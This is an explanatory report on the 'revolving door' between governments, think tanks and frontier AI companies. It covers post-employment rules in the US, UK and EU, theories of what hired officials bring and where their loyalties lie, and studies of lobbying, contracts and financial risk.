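# Former government officials and think-tank analysts in frontier AI companies

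## The companies, the think tanks and the routes between them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Think tanks are organisations outside government that research public policy and argue for particular policies. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND are American think tanks that write a good deal about AI. In recent years frontier AI companies have taken on former ministers, intelligence chiefs, White House advisers and think-tank scholars, some as full-time staff and others as directors, trustees or part-time advisers.

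The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates or buys from. The term is usually critical. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which public policy is bent towards the interests of the regulated industry. In one case, Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force procurement official, received a nine-month prison sentence for approving a Boeing contract at inflated prices to improve her chances of a job there. Defenders answer that regulators need to understand the industry they oversee, and that former regulators improve compliance at their new employers. In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo examined 6,430 directors and executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 and concluded that both camps treat very different moves as one thing. They say it matters which agency a person left, how senior that person was and what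 job came next.

### Why governments matter to these companies

Governments are also customers of frontier AI companies. By August 2025 Anthropic held a $200 million prototype contract with the Pentagon, alongside Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. It also offered its models to federal agencies for a symbolic $1, which makes sense only if a foothold in government is worth more than the immediate revenue. A customer this large can also harm a supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a dispute over which military uses the company would permit, and Anthropic went to court.

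Governments also decide what the companies may sell abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic that temporarily stopped it from selling its two strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to foreigners and led to their takedown. Lutnick's department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where government staff test AI models for dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies, requires developers with high revenues to report on their safety standards and on incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. White House aides have pushed for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

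A few people made the decisions in the June dispute. Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* that Amazon took its worries about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped to reopen contact with the company. An outsider relying on the organisation chart would have approached the wrong offices, and much of the commercial case for hiring former officials is that they know whom to approach.

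### The routes

Some officials move directly from government to a company. Dan Driscoll resigned as US Army Secretary in 2026 and joined OpenAI that November. Others come from think tanks, like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment until July 2026 and became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August. A third group goes from government to a think tank and then to a company. Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, went from the White House to the Foundation for American Innovation and joined OpenAI in July 2026.

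Clear examples of people moving from company to government are harder to find. Musk is the clearest case. He was running xAI when President Trump named him in November 2024 to lead a government efficiency drive, but his task was not AI policy and he kept his companies. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan did shape the administration's AI policy, but they came from technology investing rather than a frontier AI company.

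These labels fit real careers only loosely. Cuéllar had been a White House aide under President Obama and a justice of the California Supreme Court before he ran a think tank. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic since January 2026, so he held a think-tank post and a company post at once for half a year. Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, has also held both kinds of post at once. Rules that take effect when a person leaves office barely cover such cases, because nobody has left a post.

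### The posts and their power

Board members have the most formal power, because they vote on a company's largest decisions and can dismiss its chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's public-benefit mission. Its few trustees help choose the company's directors but do not run the business.

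In August 2025 Anthropic unveiled a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of 11 outside advisers, who have no vote in the company. ExecutiveBiz, in *Anthropic Forms Advisory Council*, listed among them the former senators Jon Tester and Roy Blunt, the former CIA deputy director David Cohen, the former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan, and Fontaine. Anthropic asked them to help identify uses of its models in intelligence, cybersecurity and research, and to expand its partnerships with government. Tom's Hardware inferred that the council was a way to lock in the company's place in the national security market, which is not far from Anthropic's own description.

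Staff have less formal authority than directors but far more daily contact with the work. National security staff tell engineers what a ministry or an army needs and tell executives how such customers think. Driscoll is OpenAI's senior counsellor for national security modernisation. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) that he would advise the leadership, help internal teams understand what security organisations require, and work with government officials.

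A policy or strategy lead helps decide what the company will argue for, and sometimes what it will do. The person the lead reports to is a fair guide to how much influence the lead has. Ball reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. His team, called Strategic Futures, covers catastrophic risk, the use of AI to speed up AI development, disruption of the labour market, and relations between AI companies and governments, as Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* (2026). Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and manages the company's relations with Washington and with the other countries where it is expanding, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. A lobbyist presses officials for a particular decision, usually based on a position colleagues have already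 settled. In practice one person often does both jobs, so laws that treat them separately are awkward to apply.

### The rules on leaving office

The main American law is a criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. It restricts whom former officials may contact but places almost no limits on where they may work. That is why Scott Gottlieb could join the board of the drug company Pfizer 83 days after he stopped running the Food and Drug Administration, which approves its products.

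The restrictions increase with rank. Former executive-branch officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that they handled personally and substantially. The bar lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their final year. For one year, senior officials may not approach their old department on anyone's behalf to seek official action. For Cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff, this ban lasts two years and covers a wider set of officials, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's guidance for its employees, *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*. In Congress, the cooling-off period is one year for House members and senior staff and two years for senators, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

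The defence authorisation act for 2018 also bars three- and four-star officers, and civilians of equivalent rank, from lobbying on Defense Department matters for two years after they leave, and one- and two-star officers for one year.

President Biden's ethics pledge placed further restrictions on political appointees. It extended the one-year bar on contacting a former department to two years. It also prohibited senior appointees for a year from helping colleagues prepare contacts that they could not make themselves. President Trump revoked the pledge on 20 January 2025.

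The statute does restrict advice in one situation. For a year after leaving, a former senior official may not "aid, advise, or represent" a foreign government or political party that wants to influence American officials. Congress mostly chose not to forbid advice to private companies. Tester left the Senate in January 2025 and joined Anthropic's council seven months later, with most of his two-year ban on lobbying Congress still to run. Advising the company did not conflict with that ban. Driscoll may not lobby the Defense Department on OpenAI's behalf until two years after he left office, but he could brief the company's engineers on his first day.

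The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* (2025) require former ministers to seek advice on every new post for two years after leaving office. Former Cabinet members normally wait three months before starting one, and as a general principle no former minister may lobby the government for two years. The government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) apply similar terms to the most senior civil servants. The rules normally cover those below the senior grades for one year, and they need approval only in certain circumstances, for example if they had dealings with the new employer. The committee that advised on the most prominent cases closed in October 2025. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles top officials and special advisers (political aides appointed by ministers).

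Two of the last cases handled by Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments concerned Anthropic. One involved Rishi Sunak, who took a paid part-time post there as a senior adviser. As prime minister, he had hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched Britain's AI Safety Institute. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) to him found no sign that the job was a reward for anything he had done in office. It barred him, until two years after he left office, from lobbying the British government, initiating contact with it on Anthropic's behalf or advising on bids for its contracts. He could advise on strategy, economics and geopolitics where that did not conflict with his time as prime minister. Sunak had told the committee that the role was "akin to operating as an internal think tank" and that he would give the pay to charity.

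His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had joined Anthropic's external affairs team a few months earlier. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on that appointment barred him from engaging with the British government on the company's behalf unless the government initiated contact, and from advising on policies he had been responsible for. His job description nonetheless included supporting Anthropic's policy development and helping its leaders explain their view of AI's strategic implications. Anthropic hired someone else to deal with the British government. Since both men left Downing Street in July 2024, the two-year conditions lapsed in July 2026. The permanent ban on using privileged information still applies, as do Parliament's rules against paid lobbying.

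UK government guidance tells former ministers that they may draw on skills and experience from office but never on privileged information. The distinction is sensible but very hard to police, because outsiders can't tell which of the two a piece of advice rests on. As Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, the Ethics and Integrity Commission found in July that the rules lacked meaningful sanctions. It recommended that the government consider some, including against employers, but warned that a punitive system could put able people off public service. The Civil Service Commission began its own review in April 2026 and planned to finish in the autumn.

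The European Union gives institutions the widest power to refuse a former official's new job. Under Article 16 of its Staff Regulations, anyone who leaves the EU civil service must report any new occupation they take up within two years. The institution may forbid the work, or attach conditions, if it relates to what the person did in the last three years of service and conflicts with the institution's legitimate interests. By default, former senior staff may not lobby their old colleagues for one year on matters for which they were responsible. Refusals are rare. The European Ombudsman inspected 34 notifications from former agency staff, about half of them for private-sector jobs, and found one rejection (*Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases*, 2026).

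Former European Commissioners need the Commission's approval for new work for two years after leaving office, and a former President for three. They also face restrictions on lobbying the Commission. *Commission Decisions on post-mandate occupations* records approvals from September 2024 to June 2026 for work with Bank of America, universities and several think tanks, but none for a frontier AI company.

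These systems have much the same gaps. A former official may usually advise a company on what to seek from government, as long as someone else makes the request. The time limits are short compared with a career. The rules don't cover think-tank analysts who have never held public office, however closely they have worked with officials. Former officials can also spend the cooling-off period at a think tank, although British rules cover the think-tank job itself. When Liam Wilkinson, head of AI incubation at the UK's science and technology department, moved to the Tony Blair Institute in April 2026, the department banned him from lobbying for a year but allowed him day-to-day contact with it (DSIT, 2026).

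The law deals mainly with secrets, favours and contacts. It hardly covers the judgement a former official brings to a company's internal decisions. That leaves open what these people change in company strategy and whether their loyalty to the institutions they came from lasts.

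## Theories of what former officials bring to a company

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have several explanations for why companies hire former officials, developed mostly by studying banks, defence contractors and other older industries. An invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose that Ruth Keller starts her career as an arms-control analyst at the US State Department, then spends fifteen years at the Pentagon and ends up in charge of buying its software. A frontier AI company hires her to run its national security policy. Her hiring raises the questions of what the company thinks it is paying for and whose interests she will have in mind once she is there.

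### What the company is paying for

According to the connections hypothesis, the company is paying for the people Keller knows. Much of her value would then depend on other people's careers, and would drop when her old boss retires or the White House changes hands. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) reasoned that lobbyists who sell access to a particular legislator will follow that legislator to new subjects, and they found this pattern in American lobbying records. For example, a health care lobbyist whose contact joins a defence committee would start lobbying on defence. Similarly, if Keller's closest ally moved to the Commerce Department, the company would start sending her to meetings on export controls, even though she knows little about them.

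The temporary ban on lobbying her old department is another test of whether Keller offers more than contacts. If she didn't, the company would have little for her to do until the ban ended, beyond telling colleagues whom to call.

The knowledge hypothesis holds that companies hire former officials for their understanding of how government works. Keller knows how a budget request moves through the Pentagon, which contract clauses its lawyers refuse to drop and why an earlier software project failed. This knowledge doesn't depend on her friends keeping their jobs, and it should be useful with officials of either party. Bertrand and colleagues found a hint that this is so, since legislators deal mostly with lobbyists from their own side but cross party lines more readily for specialists. If the Pentagon rewrites its procurement code, some of Keller's knowledge will be out of date, though someone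 who knows why the old rules existed may well understand the new ones sooner.

Connections and knowledge are hard to separate, because some of what Keller knows is about people. *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* (Katic, 2015) offers a way to predict which matters more. Companies with a heavy regulatory burden need expertise, while companies whose hiring attracts little public scrutiny can exploit contacts more easily. American AI companies are fairly lightly regulated and get a great deal of publicity, so by this reasoning neither motive for hiring former officials is at its strongest, although selling to the Pentagon involves many rules and so increases the need for expertise.

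Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, the job is a reward for favours that Keller did the company while she was in office, such as steering a contract to it. If so, the company should have gained from her decisions before hiring her, and those gains should stop when she leaves the Pentagon. If it hired her for her contacts or knowledge, it should do better after she arrives. Katic found that makers of genetically modified seeds benefited from their ties to officials at the US Department of Agriculture only while those officials worked there.

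The prospect of a company job can influence officials without an explicit bargain. The economist Thomas Wollmann has studied patent examiners who later joined companies whose applications they had handled. In an article by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, he doubts that companies call new examiners with offers. He thinks it more likely that examiners learn to keep their future careers in mind. Career-minded officials might also be tough on companies, to show their ability. Studies of other industries have found both leniency and toughness, and toughness fits the knowledge hypothesis better.

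The reputation hypothesis is that a company hires someone for their respected name, which reassures governments, staff and investors. People defer to status even when it has nothing to do with the subject. The legal scholar James Kwak mentions a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs (Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*). If the hypothesis is right, a hire should be most valuable on the day of the announcement, before the person has done any work, and rank should matter more than subject expertise. The hire should keep that value after a change of government but lose it after a scandal. Few people outside the Pentagon have heard of Keller, so reputation explains her appointment poorly. It would better explain why a company might want a retired four-star general who attends a few meetings a year.

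Share prices are an imperfect test of whether former officials improve a company's reputation. Incerti (2025), in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, found that Japanese investors responded well when companies appointed senior officials from the powerful economic ministries. Those companies also later received more government loans, so investors may have been anticipating the loans rather than valuing the officials' reputations. Current and former officials and business leaders told Incerti that former bureaucrats had valuable connections but often lacked technical or managerial expertise. That criticism may not apply to Keller, who is a specialist, because Japanese officials are usually generalists.

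### Whose side she is on

Two of the main theories of loyalty come from research on central bankers, many of whom have worked in commercial banks, finance ministries or both. Adolph (2003) distinguished a socialisation hypothesis, that careers shape people's beliefs about the right policy, from a career incentives hypothesis, that people act with their next job in mind.

If socialisation is at work, Keller has absorbed the Pentagon's views and brings them to the company. She thinks a supplier who sets conditions on the use of its product is being unreasonable, because everyone she worked with for fifteen years thought so. The finance scholar Kimberly Cornaggia suggests in the Chicago Booth article that people tend to remember happy things about places they have left, so Keller's attachment to the Pentagon may even grow after she leaves.

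Imprinting is a narrower version of the same idea. It holds that the first years of a career shape people most, because that is when they learn what good work looks like. By this theory, Keller's early work at the State Department and in arms control would have shaped her more than her far longer time at the Pentagon.

Career incentives can influence former officials who feel no attachment to their old institution. If Keller hopes to return to government as an under secretary, she has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Pentagon while the company pays her salary. If she owns shares in the company and plans to stay, her incentives favour the company. A CV is not much help in telling these motives from socialisation because, as Adolph's book *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* explains, people absorb an institution's beliefs in the same years that they acquire the knowledge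 and contacts that get them their next job.

People may also simply take on the interests of whatever post they hold. Kwak draws on social identity theory, according to which everyone belongs to several groups and acts on the membership that is most prominent at the moment. Keller's colleagues, targets and email address all remind her that she works for the company. Such ties can form even when people are assigned to a group arbitrarily. In one experiment Kwak describes, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, though the army had formed the platoons at random.

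The case of Cédric O, a former French digital minister, shows how hard it can be to tell a new loyalty from an old one. He had a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, but he joined the French AI start-up Mistral as a co-founder and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from some requirements. Two of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) raised his case. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) cites his move among the ways the industry resists regulation. On that reading, he had taken up the interests of his new company. But he might also have wanted a French AI company to succeed for much the same reasons he had as a minister.

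The simplest explanation is selection, meaning that the company hired Keller because she already agreed with it. Ben Lourie, who studied stock analysts who went to work for companies they had covered, asks in the Chicago Booth article, "If your opinion isn't bullish, why would they hire you?" One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies can similarly support academics whose sincere convictions happen to suit them, "rather than paying them to change their view".

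As long as the Pentagon and the company both want a large contract, all of these theories predict that Keller will work hard to get it. Their predictions differ in a dispute, for example if the Pentagon demands, two years after she arrives, that the company lift its ban on using its models to choose targets.

| Theory | What Keller argues inside the company | What would count against the theory |
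|---|---|---|
| Socialisation | Lift the ban, even if this costs the company staff or customers | She defends the ban against her old department |
| Imprinting | Keep the ban, on arms-control grounds | Her view matches her last government post, not her first |
| Career incentives | Whatever pleases the institution she hopes will employ her next | Her view stays the same when her plans change |
| Current post | Whatever is best for the company | She takes the Pentagon's side at the company's expense |
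| Selection | What she was already arguing before the company approached her | Her view changes after she joins |

A single dispute will rarely reveal a former official's motives. If Keller sides with the Pentagon, she may believe in its case or want a job there under the next president, and an observer would have to follow her for longer to tell which. If she is thinking of her career, she should lose interest in pleasing the Pentagon once she has decided never to go back. If she adopts the interests of each post she holds, her views should shift again when she moves to the next one.

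### Cultural capture in both directions

Most writing on the revolving door is about companies influencing officials, and some of that influence involves neither money nor jobs. Kwak calls it cultural capture. He uses it to explain why American financial regulators so often sided with the banks before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when many of the regulators sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public. He argues that people are more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, look up to or meet socially. In 2010, an official from a large bank's own regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook the official for a member of a visiting team from the new consumer protection bureau.

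Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials and industry people resemble each other and mix socially, where the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and where the issues are technically complex. AI meets several of these conditions. It is complex, and Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing information they would need to regulate it well. In seven of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts worried about the influence of status, including politicians' wish to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". None of them suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks, but the interviews took place before most of the recent moves from government into AI companies, and regulators' attitudes may have changed since.

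This mechanism could also change the views of the company's staff rather than the official's. Keller has read intelligence reports that her new colleagues will never see. When she tells engineers that a rival power is close to fielding a dangerous weapon, they cannot check the claim, much as a bank regulator could not check the mathematics behind a new financial product. A retired general also has prestige that does not come from money, and defending the country is an admirable purpose. Engineers could come to see the Pentagon's priorities as common sense without anyone asking them to.

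However, Keller is one person among hundreds or thousands of company staff, and she sees them every day. By Kwak's own reasoning about relationships, they should influence her more than she influences them. It is more plausible that government would influence the company if the company hires many former officials, if they hold senior posts, or if staff spend so much time with government customers that those customers become the people whose respect matters to them.

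Governments may also want this influence. In Japan, civil servants typically retire at around 60, and ministries have long helped find them jobs in companies and non-profit organisations. Incerti argues that ministries do this partly to keep informal channels of influence open, and partly to show recruits that modest pay now will lead to a good job later. Incerti measured what the employers gained, chiefly loans and contracts, but not whether ministries influenced their decisions, so this kind of influence remains more of a theory than a finding. American officials like Keller usually find their own jobs, so their old departments have less influence over them.

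### Telling selection from influence

The strongest objection to claims that former officials change companies is that selection and influence can look the same from outside. If a company's policy papers become more hawkish after it hires a former official, she may have persuaded her colleagues, or they may have already decided to move in that direction and hired her to help.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve this. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved the point for friendships in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. If you jump off a bridge after your friend does, you may be copying your friend, or you may have become friends because you both enjoy that sort of thing. If a hidden taste for thrills makes people more likely both to become friends and to jump, then your friend's jump is evidence of your friend's taste,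 and your friendship is evidence that you share it. One friend's behaviour therefore predicts the other's even if neither influences the other. Accounting for how each of them behaved earlier does not remove the problem.

The same reasoning applies to a company and the people it hires. The hidden trait is what Keller and the executives privately thought before they met. Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can measure influence if they can observe either the part of the trait that drives the behaviour or the part that creates the tie. Here, that means knowing what the company's leaders already intended or why they picked Keller. Her earlier articles and the company's earlier policy papers give only partial evidence of this, because people do not publish everything they think.

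The same pattern can appear because Keller and the company are responding to the same events, such as a war, a new president or a strong Chinese model. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats such common exposure as a source of error separate from people's tendency to befriend those like themselves. Commercial interest can also produce the pattern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a submission in which OpenAI argued that state-level AI rules could undermine national security. A company that wants fewer state rules has a reason to make this argument whether or not it employs anyone from the Pentagon.

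Internal documents would be the best evidence of cultural capture, though even they can be ambiguous. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that it is difficult to prove, then points to emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of the bank Goldman Sachs. One official wrote of "good people who have done one bad thing", which Kwak takes as a sign that the official sympathised with the people he was investigating. But Kwak allows that the agency might have lost the broader case that some of its staff wanted to bring.

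Without such documents, comparisons can help. If a company tried to hire Keller, she turned it down, and its policy still moved towards her views, then her presence was not necessary for the change. If a company instead hired her for her views on China, and its arms control policy then began to follow her views on that subject, selection is a much weaker explanation.

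## What companies gain from hiring officials: studies of other industries

Eckstein and colleagues found 495 former government officials among 6,430 directors and executives of 500 large American companies, and 298 of the companies had at least one, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). Most of these former officials sit on boards, and more than a third took the job within two years of leaving government. Of the 495, 83 came from the military and 65 from the Federal Reserve, while few or none came from the Federal Trade Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency.

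Counts like these show that companies want such people, but they don't measure what the companies gain. Economists have tried to measure those gains by studying lobbying fees, government contracts, share prices and the riskiness of banks. None of the economists discussed here examined AI companies separately, so their results can only suggest what OpenAI or Anthropic might gain.

### The price of access

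Congressional aides who become lobbyists offer a test of the connections hypothesis, because an aide whose old boss leaves Congress loses a contact there but still knows how Congress works. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) follows 1,113 former aides in half-year steps from 1998 to 2008. It matches congressional payroll records and a directory of lobbyists to the reports that American lobbying firms must file on each client, which give the fee and the names of the lobbyists who did the work. Of these aides, 88 had a former boss leave the Senate and 145 had one leave the House. About half of these departures were retirements, and most of the others were election defeats.

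The researchers compared each of these lobbyists with others whose old bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. This separates the effect of a boss's departure from the effect of a party losing influence after an election defeat, which would hurt all its former aides. When a senator left office, a former aide's revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. The standard error implies a range of roughly 10% to 38%. For former aides to House members, the estimated loss was about 10% and barely distinguishable from zero.

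The timing supports the view that the departure caused the loss. Revenue dropped in the first half-year after the senator left, with no downward drift beforehand, and was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss also depended on the politician's power. Aides to members of the Senate Finance Committee lost 36%, and aides to members of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, lost 35%. Aides whose former bosses sat on neither these nor the Appropriations committees had no measurable loss.

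This is strong evidence that clients pay for contacts, but a lobbyist who loses a senator still keeps about three-quarters of the revenue. That remainder reflects expertise and reputation, but also the lobbyist's other contacts, which the researchers could not observe. The study is also a limited guide for AI companies because it measured what clients were willing to pay, not whether they got the laws they wanted, and left out lobbyists on a company's own payroll. A company's lobbying budget doesn't reveal how effective any one employee is, so someone like the invented Ruth Keller would not appear in the data. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suggest that former agency staff may rely less on contacts and more on expertise than congressional aides do.

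### Advisers who never register as lobbyists

Tom Daschle, a former Senate Democratic leader, joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser in 2004. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million that year to $6.6 million the next. Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016, by which time he had worked for three firms with large lobbying practices. American law requires people to register only if they spend at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying, and lobbyists calculate that share themselves.

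D'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, tested whether Daschle's case was typical by studying the 129 American lobbying firms that averaged ten or more registered lobbyists between 1998 and 2012. They found 43 former members and staff of Congress who worked at these firms without registering. A firm's revenue was about 20% higher while it employed one of them, after allowing for its number of registered lobbyists. The rise was 11% to 12% when measured by changes over a single year, which removes longer trends in a firm's growth.

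Revenue might rise around these hires because a busy firm is hiring more people of every kind. To test this, the researchers reconstructed old staff lists from archived web pages and looked at unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress. They found no consistent rise in revenue when these employees joined. In a separate test of 26 arrivals at firms with no shadow lobbyist at the time, revenue was fairly flat for the two years before the arrival and then jumped.

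The unregistered advisers brought in about as much as the median registered lobbyist, supposedly while spending no more than 20% of their working time on lobbying. Either they were exceptionally good or some of them were lobbying for more than 20% of their time. D'Este and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of illegality, since nobody outside the firms can observe how the advisers spent their time.

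The study covers only 43 people and found no such gain at smaller firms. A firm might also recruit a former senator because it expects a new client in the senator's field, in which case the jump would follow the hire without being caused by it. Still, the number of unregistered advisers grew quickly after 2007, when Congress tightened the rules on former staff who become lobbyists, and the fees suggest that clients valued them anyway. If so, a company may lose little when the law lets a former official advise but not lobby, as is the case for several recent hires at Anthropic and OpenAI.

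### Government contracts

The largest study of the revolving door, Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), concerns government contracts. It traced the careers of 420,153 people who held top posts at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018. It counted anyone who had worked at one of 187 federal agencies, including the Pentagon and the Food and Drug Administration, as a "former regulator". In an average year, about half of the companies had at least one former regulator, and nearly 18% had someone who had made a direct transition, meaning a move from agency to company within two years. The median gap for these moves was about five weeks.

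Emery and Faccio then looked at each company's contracts with the official's old agency in the years around the hire. If a software company hired a Navy official, for example, they in effect tested whether its chance of a Navy contract rose relative to three benchmarks: its own earlier record with the Navy, the record of other companies in its industry with the Navy that year, and its own record with other agencies that year. These comparisons keep company growth or a bigger Navy budget from looking like an effect of the hire, because growth would bring the company more contracts from every agency and a bigger budget would bring more Navy contracts to every company. The results could still mislead if something else changed only between this company and the Navy, such as the Navy suddenly wanting a product that only this company sells.

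After a company hired an official directly from a government agency, its yearly chance of winning a contract with that agency was between 74.3% and 87.1% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. For example, if 10 of 100 companies would normally win a contract from an agency in a given year, about 17 to 19 would win one at these rates after all 100 had hired someone straight from that agency.

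| Year relative to the hire | Estimated rise | Winners among the 100 companies | Statistically distinguishable from no rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more years before | baseline | 10 | |
| Two years before | 39% | 13.9 | No |
| One year before | 75% | 17.5 | Yes |
| Year of the hire | 56% | 15.6 | No |
| One year after | 82% | 18.2 | Yes |
| Two years after | 87% | 18.7 | Yes |
| Three or more years after | 74% | 17.4 | Yes |

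The number of winners rises from 10 to 17 or 18 in the year before the official arrives, and is 17 to 19 after the hire, which makes it hard to credit the official with the gain. Emery and Faccio accept that companies may hire officials to help carry out contracts they have just won. They conclude that companies tend to recruit from an agency when they expect to do more business with it, and they call their main findings "descriptive in nature".

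The percentages also make the underlying change look larger. In the real data, a company had a contract with a given agency in only 2.75 of every 100 cases per year, and the hire was associated with roughly two more. If the gain is a fixed two in 100 rather than a proportion, the 10 winners in the example become about 12. Emery and Faccio also repeated the analysis with a comparison group of companies in the same industry with similar size, profits and market value. Relative to that group's higher average of 5.6 in 100, the gains after the hire were 38% to 56%, or 14 to 16 winners in the example. In that test, the rise in the year before the hire was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although it was still more than half as large as the rise in the year after.

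Hiring people who had left an agency more than two years earlier brought no increase in contracts. Emery and Faccio take this as evidence that the gains come from recent knowledge or contacts. That is a reasonable reading, but these people had left a median of 14 years earlier and had spent less time in government, so many companies may have hired them for reasons unrelated to their old agency. The study also tested whether contracts fall when an official leaves the company, as they should if the official was winning them. It found only a small decline that could easily be chance, though the company may have learned what it needed by then.

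Since contracts rose before the hire, the job could also have been part of a quid pro quo. Emery and Faccio reasoned that corrupt bargains would involve people with the power to carry them out, so they looked at presidential appointees who moved to companies in the year after an election. They found no sign that these companies had won unusually many contracts beforehand. But the margin of error is several times larger than the effect found for officials in general, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Bargains like Darleen Druyun's with Boeing may be rare, but this study can't establish how often they happen.

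### What the government pays

Companies with a recent official in a top post were also more likely to renegotiate a contract's price upwards after signing it. They did so on 2.10% of their contracts, compared with 0.86% for companies without one. Their increases were larger by about 50% of the original contract value, which is 24.0% more than the average increase.

Emery and Faccio combine the two effects to estimate the cost to the government. On a $100 contract, the expected price rise is $1.62 at a company without a recent official (0.86% of contracts rise in price, by an average of 188%) and $5.00 at a company with one (2.10% of contracts, by an average of 238%). Companies with recent officials signed contracts worth $813 billion over the period, so the $3.38 difference implies an extra cost of about $27.5 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because it applies an average percentage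 to every dollar, while the study found much smaller percentage increases on large contracts.

The researchers found the effect in fixed-price contracts, which agencies tend to use for simpler jobs, and not in contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs. This counts against one innocent explanation, that companies hire officials when they expect complicated work, which often costs more than planned. In an article for the website ProMarket, Emery and Faccio suggest that some companies bid low to win and then raise the price, and that a former official's familiarity with the agency's procedures and decision-makers would be very useful for this. If so, the knowledge hypothesis is less reassuring than it sounds, because knowing how an agency works includes knowing its weaknesses.

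### Share prices and risk

Lobbying fees and contracts show what a company receives from outside, but a study of financial companies gives more evidence of what a former official might change inside one. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined American financial companies that hired people from the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and four other regulators between 2001 and 2015.

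When a company announced that it had hired a former regulator, its share price rose that day by an average of 0.6% relative to others in its industry, which would be $60 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The average rise was 0.8% if the person joined the board or became one of the top three executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain on average. Investors evidently expected former regulators to benefit these companies, but as with the Japanese companies that Incerti studied, we can't tell from share prices alone what benefit they expected.

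The companies then became less risky. In the quarter after the hire, company-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. They also reduced their debt relative to equity and paid out less in dividends. Companies with a former regulator were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee.

Shive and Forster made several comparisons to test whether the hires contributed to the fall in risk. Risk did not fall when companies hired executives with no regulatory experience, so new management alone was not the cause. Nor did it fall when they hired someone from an agency that did not regulate them, so a distinguished government career was not enough. The falls were mostly larger after hires from agencies that monitor banks' safety than after hires from agencies that police markets. This pattern seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and it fits the idea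 that former supervisors bring useful knowledge of how to reduce risk.

One comparison involved bank chief executives whom other banks had elected to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. These executives gained experience of the regulator, but their companies had not chosen to hire a regulator, and risk at their companies did not fall. Knowledge of regulation may therefore have little effect unless the company already wants to change. However, executives learn much less about regulation from serving on a Reserve Bank's board than they would from working as bank supervisors.

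An earlier draft of the study gave more credit to the officials. Boesler and Kearns (2015), in *'Revolving Door' Between Fed and Banks Spins Faster*, quoted the researchers as saying that the results may suggest "ex-regulators initiate or facilitate a policy of risk reduction". The published paper concludes that companies often hire former regulators because they see a need to become safer, perhaps because their regulator has told them to. In that case the official would still have helped to reduce risk, but by carrying out a decision the company had already made.

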